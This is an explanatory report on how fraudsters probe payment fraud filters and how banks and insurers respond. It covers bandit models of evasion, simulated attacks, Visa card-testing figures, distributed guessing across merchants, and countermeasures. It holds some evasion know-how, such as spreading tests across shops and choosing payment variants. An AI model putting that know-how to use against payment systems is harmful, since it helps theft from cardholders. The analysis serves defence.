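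When the attackers had limited knowledge of the target, the detectors caught 55% to 91% of the attacks. The attacks still lasted up to a couple of months on average, and mean losses ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000 depending on the setting. The prober in this simulation could influence the direction in which the filter changed, whereas the usual assumption in bandit theory is that a changing filter makes learning harder.

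Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence. Before any attack, the defender alters genuine transactions to resemble evasive frauds, finds the ones the detector misses, labels them as fraud and retrains the detector with them. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the attack completely, and otherwise reduced the average amount stolen by 32% to 96%. The main exception was a detector based on active learning, which improved less and sometimes became worse. The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model.

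## How fraud filters in service depart from the theory

Most of the simulated fraudsters never lost a card to a rejection, never had to wait for an answer and never faced a detector that had changed since their last attempt. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* analyses how such conditions affect an attack and notes that researchers have rarely studied them together. For example, work on bank fraud leaves out delayed answers, and work on attacks against streaming data leaves out features hidden from the attacker.

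The table lists the main differences between the theory and a fraud filter in service.

| Usual assumption in theory | Fraud filter in service | Effect on evasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prober can test before attacking | Each attempt is a real payment | Slows it, unless the prober can test elsewhere |
| The prober can keep trying | A rejection can cost the card or account | Slows it, less so if cards are plentiful |
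| An attempt's chance of passing is fixed | It depends on card and merchant history that the prober can't see | Slows it |
| Answers concern fraud and are final | A decline may have another cause, and an approval may not last | Slows it |
| The filter stays the same | The bank retrains it | Usually slows it, but can help a prober whose frauds enter the training data as genuine |
| One prober faces one filter | Probers pool results, or one prober faces many filters | Speeds it up, unless someone compares attempts centrally |
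| Every acceptance is worth the same | The payoff is money | Can do either |
| The defender knows which attempts were bad | The defender finds out late, and only about some | Speeds it up |
| The prober sees every answer at once | The defender can delay, blur or withhold answers | Slows it, at a cost to honest customers |

### No free test

Someone attacking an image classifier can send thousands of queries to refine one image and then use only the finished version. A fraudster's queries are themselves payments, so Lunghi and colleagues do not distinguish querying from attacking. They also object that image attacks start a new local search for each image, and so need about as many queries for the hundredth image as for the first. A fraudster with few cards needs early attempts to make later ones more successful, so bandit regret is a better measure for fraud than the number of queries.

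Malware authors can probe classifiers more easily, because they can submit files to public scanning services. *Needles in a Haystack* (Graziano and colleagues, 2015) examined submissions to a public sandbox, a service that runs a file in isolation and reports what it does. It found developers who appeared to be testing their own unfinished malware. Samples from some well-known targeted attacks had also reached the sandbox months or years before anyone detected them in use, though a victim or a security researcher may have submitted them rather than the malware's author.

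Because this kind of testing happens away from the live target, the target may receive only the last few versions of a file that failed dozens of times elsewhere, and its log will omit the earlier attempts. The malware writer also takes a risk by using public scanners, because many antivirus companies train on files submitted there. Fraudsters have no close equivalent to this kind of testing, because a bank's decision depends on records that only the bank and its partners hold.

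### What a rejection costs

A fraudster needs a stolen or cloned card to make a payment. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* concludes that attackers must use transactions very sparingly. It also considers attackers with unlimited cards. They could use each card only once while learning, so it would not matter if the bank then blocked it, and they could learn before the filter changed much. The paper regards an unlimited supply as unrealistic but leaves open how many cards would make the threat serious.

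In the ten-variant example, where each account closed at its third rejection, a reliable search for the best variant took about 62 accounts. It would take more if banks linked the accounts or changed the filter during the search.

Criminals may easily find large numbers of stolen cards. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) reports a 220% rise over six months in the cases Visa opened about recovered accounts, meaning stolen card details that investigators have found. Single releases on criminal markets contained hundreds of thousands of accounts. Nairametrics' *Visa Report* (2026) gives a further increase of more than 1,200% for the first half of 2026 in card details that Visa recovered from data breaches.

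These figures don't measure how many usable cards a prober can buy, because once Visa has recovered a card's details, it can alert the bank, which can replace the card. The increase could come from more theft or from better searching by Visa, but it still suggests that defenders shouldn't count on a shortage of card numbers.

### Hidden histories

Fraud filters also use the history of the card and the merchant's terminal, so the same attempt can be accepted on Monday and rejected on Thursday, after the bank has learned of other frauds at that terminal.

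When a filter's decision depends on card history that the prober can't see, repeated attempts on one card are less useful. Suppose a variant passes 60% of the time on half of all cards and never on the other half, so that its average acceptance rate is 30%. Three attempts on three different cards have a 66% chance of at least one acceptance, but three on the same card have only a 47% chance. A prober who doesn't know about the two groups might also abandon a good variant after trying it on a card where it never passes.

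In the FRAUD-RLA simulations, hiding the cardholder's history from the attacker protected a random forest well but a neural network hardly at all. Real fraudsters may not try to work around the missing history. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that most fraudsters pay no attention to how a cardholder behaved before the first fraud on the card.

A prober's own payments also become part of the history the filter uses. If five quick purchases make the sixth look suspicious, the acceptance rate depends on the prober's earlier choices. Policy regret covers this kind of dependence.

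The attacker must then also choose when to attack. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* discusses a model in which an attacker must make k successful attacks in n successive opportunities and cannot return to one after passing it up. This resembles the secretary problem, in which an employer tries to hire the best of a series of applicants and each decision is final. The simplest version assumes that the attacker can rank the opportunities seen so far, which a fraudster who can't see the histories would do poorly.

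### Declines and approvals that mislead

Banks decline payments for many reasons unrelated to fraud, such as an empty account, an expired card or a technical fault. If the prober can't tell these declines from fraud declines, every variant appears worse than it is and the measured differences between variants shrink.

The Lai–Robbins rate gives a rough estimate of how many more times a prober tries poor variants when payments also fail for reasons unrelated to the fraud filter. In the ten-variant example with 1,000 attempts, it implies about 34 tries of each poor variant if there are no such failures. If half of the payments that the filter would accept fail for another reason, the acceptance rates fall from 30% and 5% to 15% and 2.5%, and the number of tries rises to about 78. If one in ten fails this way, it rises only to about 39. A message giving the reason for each decline would remove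 the problem, because the prober could ignore declines that did not come from the filter.

An accepted payment doesn't show that the variant is safe to use again, because human investigators may examine a suspicious payment after it has gone through and then block the card. A merchant may also cancel an order before sending the goods.

Counting approvals can lead a prober to prefer the wrong variant, because some approved payments fail later checks. Suppose the filter approves variant A 40% of the time and variant B 20% of the time, but only 25% of A's approved payments survive later checks, compared with 75% of B's. The prober would choose A, although A succeeds 10% of the time and B 15%. Waiting for the final result avoids this mistake but slows learning. Someone buying goods that arrive instantly may not care about later checks, except that failing one can mean losing the card.

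### Retraining

Customers' habits change, so banks keep updating their filters even when nobody is attacking them. Researchers often assume that an attack is too fast for these changes to matter. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* gives reasons to doubt this for card fraud: a prober has few cards, gets some answers late and may trigger an automatic block by paying too often.

A prober who makes 200 attempts a day can finish a 200-attempt search in one day and use the result until the next update. At ten attempts a day, the search takes 20 days, and a bank that retrains weekly might change which variant works best before the prober finds it. Lunghi and colleagues think updates may come too late to stop an attack already in progress.

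Criminals also adapt. A fraudster who has tricked a customer can load the victim's card onto a phone. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes criminals waiting longer after this step before spending. Fraud in the first seven days after a card was loaded fell by 29% from 2023 to 2024. Visa suggests that banks treat the first payment with such a card as suspicious even if it comes weeks later. This evidence shows that fraudsters changed their behaviour, but not whether they learned to from declined payments, each other or reading about the rules.

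Retraining can also help the prober, as it helped Paladini and colleagues' simulated attackers. According to the 2023 analysis, getting enough accepted frauds into the training data is difficult because banks process so many transactions, but it is easier when recent data has a disproportionate influence on the updated model.

### One prober, many shops

In the theory, the prober tests a single filter, but an online fraudster can choose among thousands of shops, each of which sees only the attempts made against it.

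*Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (Ali, Arief and colleagues, 2017) examined the payment sites of 400 leading online merchants. It found that the sites differed in how they checked card details, and that an attacker could combine their responses to guess details that no single site would reveal. Newcastle University's *Six seconds to hack a credit card* (2016) reported that this could take as little as six seconds. Neither the Visa network nor the banks detected the repeated invalid attempts.

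Combining answers helps most when a large question can be split into smaller ones. If two unknowns have 100 possible values each, a prober who can test only whole combinations may need 10,000 queries, while one who can test each unknown separately needs at most 200. The missing safeguard was a shared count of attempts across shops. If each of 400 shops allows ten attempts, a prober gets 4,000, but a network that counts them together can stop the guessing at ten. According to iTnews' *Distributed guessing attack could reveal Visa card details*, Mastercard's central checks detected the guessing after fewer than ten tries.

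The Newcastle work showed what was possible in 2016, but it does not show how often criminals did it or how current systems would respond. Visa wrote in 2025 that criminals were still spreading tests across merchants around the world, so that each merchant saw too few to exceed its limits. Visa now looks for such patterns across its network, which is a form of stateful detection. It also sells fraud detection services, so it has a commercial interest in stressing what individual merchants miss.

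The evidence that criminals pool information is less direct. Visa describes an illegal card shop that removes duplicates from its stock so that buyers get card details nobody else has sold. This saves buyers from wasting attempts on cards that others have already used up, but it doesn't show that buyers share information about which payments a particular bank's filter accepts.

### Card testing in figures

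The best public records of probing in payments concern card testing, which Visa calls enumeration. Visa defines it as automated testing of payment details through online transactions to guess a card's full number, security code or expiry date. Attackers are searching for valid cards rather than weaknesses in a fraud model, and each failed guess usually rules out only one possibility. These records therefore show how much automated probing payment systems face, but are only indirect evidence of how fast attackers learn to get past a classifier.

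The table combines that report with Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) and the later figures reported by Nairametrics. All the figures come from Visa, which is reporting on its own defences.

| Period | Testing activity | Related losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 22% more test transactions than in the previous half-year | About $1.1 billion over one year |
| July–December 2025 | Visa blocked 13% more separate attacks | 16% lower than a year earlier |
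| January–June 2026 | 35% more testing than a year earlier; Visa blocked three times as many test transactions as in the previous half-year | 21.4% lower than a year earlier |

If the figures for early 2026 are comparable, losses per unit of testing fell by about 42% in a year. This is consistent with Visa's explanation that its defences improved. But losses can follow a test by months, so part of the fall may reflect earlier tests. Criminals may also have made more low-quality guesses, which would increase the volume of testing without increasing losses.

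Individual tests seem to be worth very little. Visa counted hundreds of millions of suspected test transactions in the second half of 2024. Even at the low end of that range, $1.1 billion a year comes to roughly $3 per attempt or less. The attack is profitable only if attempts cost almost nothing, unlike those of a fraudster who loses a purchased card with each rejection. The number of test transactions also rose faster than the number of cards involved (22% against 8%), so criminals made about 13% more attempts per card.

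The 2025 report's figure of $1.1 billion in annual losses may repeat an older estimate. The Paypers' *Visa announces generative AI-powered fraud solution*, about a product launch in 2024, had already given the same figure.

Some tested accounts suffer fraud quickly, while others are on sale at least a year later. According to the product announcement, 33% of tested accounts suffered fraud within five days of a criminal obtaining the details. A year later, Visa examined accounts on offer at two illegal card shops and linked 85% to 93% of them to testing at least 12 months earlier. Both findings can be true because the first is a share of tested accounts and the second is a share of accounts on sale. Cards that criminals use within days are presumably less likely to be on sale a year later. Visa concludes that criminals deliberately let stolen details age, but some sellers may just have had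 old stock.

Visa's monitoring rules, which Visa (2025) summarises in a fact sheet, also set thresholds for merchants, at 300,000 test transactions a month and 20% of all the merchant's authorisation requests. Both counts include declined attempts. Most of the attempts in a guessing attack are declined, so a rule that counted only completed fraud would miss nearly all of them. *What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, a help page from the payment processor Checkout.com, lists a charge of $8 per dispute or reported fraud for merchants with excessive testing. Merchants therefore bear part of the cost of probing, which gives them a reason to make it harder.

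### What the records miss

All these counts leave out probing that nobody recognised. If criminals disguised their tests better, recorded probing could fall even as actual probing increased.

A bank that counts only blocked and reported fraud can greatly overstate its block rate. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 frauds, the bank blocks 900, and customers report 60 of the 100 that pass. The recorded block rate is 94% (900 of 960), but the true rate is 90%. If 500 frauds pass instead, in amounts so small that customers still report only 60, the recorded rate is still 89%, although the true rate has fallen to 50%.

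The way a fraud measure is defined can also hide evasion. Visa counts fraud from newly loaded cards only if it occurs within seven days of activation. Criminals who wait eight days reduce this figure even if they steal just as much. Visa noticed this because it also looked at later fraud, but a reader who saw only the 29% fall could take it for a success.

The European Banking Authority's reporting rules cover only payments that banks carried out. The official fraud reports it publishes with the European Central Bank therefore omit declined tests, which provide most of the evidence that someone is probing a filter.

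### Money instead of acceptances

The simplest bandit model gives every acceptance a reward of 1, but a fraudster would rather have one payment of $500 than ten of $20. If the filter accepts 60% of $20 payments and 10% of $500 payments, the average return per attempt is $12 for the smaller payments and $50 for the larger ones. A prober who maximises acceptances chooses the smaller payments and earns about a quarter as much per attempt as one who maximises money.

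Rare, large rewards take longer to evaluate. The large payment is worth more than the small one as long as its acceptance rate is above 2.4%. If the true rate were 10%, a prober who tried it 20 times would still have a 12% chance of seeing no acceptances, and might wrongly give up. Focusing on money can therefore slow learning while raising the damage from each success. If the prober also loses a card with each rejection, the price of the cards reduces the return on large payments more than on small ones, because the filter rejects large payments more often.

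Counting frauds is not enough, because losses can rise while the fraud rate falls. According to Investing News Network's *Visa Report*, Canada's rate of enumeration fraud fell 28.8% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, but the money lost rose 11.7%. If the rate counts frauds per payment and the number of payments stayed the same, the average loss per fraud rose by about 57%. Canada and Europe were the only regions where the amount lost rose while the rate fell. Criminals may have chosen larger payments or better cards, or a few large cases may have dominated the quarter.

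### The defender's partial answers

A bank also learns from incomplete feedback. When it accepts a fraudulent payment, it usually finds out only if the customer disputes the charge, which can take weeks. When it declines a payment, there is no charge to dispute, so it may never find out whether the payment was honest.

That is why Visa calls what it blocks "presumed" fraud. Investing News Network's *Visa's AI-Powered Fraud Defenses Help Protect Holiday Shoppers* (2026) reports that Visa blocked 60% more presumed fraud by value in the United States between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The increase could have come from more fraud, more shopping, or a stricter filter that turned away more honest customers.

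Late disputes give a prober time to keep using a variant that passes the filter. If customers take 30 days to dispute a fraud and the prober gets 20 payments a day through with the same variant, the prober can make 600 payments before the bank receives its first label. Other signals may reveal the pattern sooner, but a model that learns only from disputes cannot use them.

Insurers have a similar problem, because they can usually establish fraud only by investigating a claim. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) examines the common practice of investigating the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. This is the greedy rule from bandit theory, with the defender as the player. An insurer that never investigates low-scoring claims gets no evidence that its scores for them are wrong.

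One proposal is to choose claims for investigation at random, each with a probability proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. Suppose an insurer can investigate 50 claims, and its model gives 100 claims a 20% chance of fraud and another 900 a 1% chance. If the model is right, choosing all 50 from the top group finds ten frauds on average. The randomised rule selects about 34 claims from the top group and 16 from the rest, and finds about seven frauds.

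The insurer gives up catching three frauds in return for information. If a new scheme has raised the true fraud rate in the low group to 10%, that group contains 90 frauds. The insurer would never find any of them under the usual rule, but would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one in the first batch under the randomised rule.

The difficulty is a lack of data rather than a distorted calculation. Revelas and colleagues prove that an insurer can update its model as if it had picked the investigated claims at random, provided its choices depend only on what it has already observed. In their simulations, an insurer using the usual rule could still fail to learn the true pattern however long the rule ran, while one using the randomised rule appeared to learn it. With Thompson sampling, which they also tested, the insurer could be slow to learn about groups where fraud is rare. The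 simulations use a simple model of fraud in which fraudsters don't react to the insurer.

A blind spot of this kind is more useful to a prober than a single accepted attempt. It can last through any number of updates, because retraining on the same selective labels doesn't correct it.

### Delayed, blurred and withheld answers

A defender can also reduce what the prober learns. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) gives an early account of this. It describes the system that checked activity on the social network, then about 25 billion actions a day. In the paper's account, the contest is a cycle in which an attack begins, the defender detects it and responds, and the attacker eventually notices the response and changes the attack. The defender wants to detect attacks quickly and keep the response unnoticed for as long as possible, so it helps to make the response hard to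 recognise. Stein, Chen and Mangla built the system and were explaining its design, so the paper is better evidence of what Facebook thought useful than of how long this delayed attackers.

Delaying the accept-or-reject response works best when the prober is in a hurry or the filter changes often. A social network can delay its response to a suspicious post with little downside. A shop can hold an order before dispatch, but a customer at checkout expects an answer within seconds.

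Randomly refusing acceptable payments to confuse probers does a bank more harm than good. Suppose it refuses 5% of them. A prober using the ten-step halving search from the 1,000-step example could submit each rejected payment up to three times in total before accepting the result. The search would then take about 20 queries instead of ten, and the chance of an error from random refusals would be at most about 1 in 800. The bank would turn away 50,000 of every million honest payments. It could prevent the prober from averaging out the refusals by fixing the random choice for each card, but that would not help honest customers.

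A shop that reports only that a payment failed leaves the prober unsure whether the cause was the fraud filter, a wrong detail or an empty account. An honest customer who mistyped a number is equally unsure and may give up or phone the bank. Hiding the reason also achieves little if another page reveals whether the card is valid. Visa describes criminals who look for signs that a card is valid while adding it to a customer account at a large retailer.

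Companies disclose little about how many honest customers such measures affect. Visa reviews the likely effect on legitimate activity before it blocks a suspected testing attack. When it launched its new scoring tool in 2024, it claimed that the tool produced 85% fewer false alarms than other risk models. The figure is Visa's own, and it doesn't show how many customers the remaining false alarms affected.

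*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* warns against both underestimating and overestimating probers. A bank that underestimates them may leave itself open to a new attack, while one that overestimates them accepts more false alarms or misses more ordinary fraud for protection it doesn't need. To avoid both errors, the bank would have to know how many skilled probers it faces, but this is where its records are least reliable.
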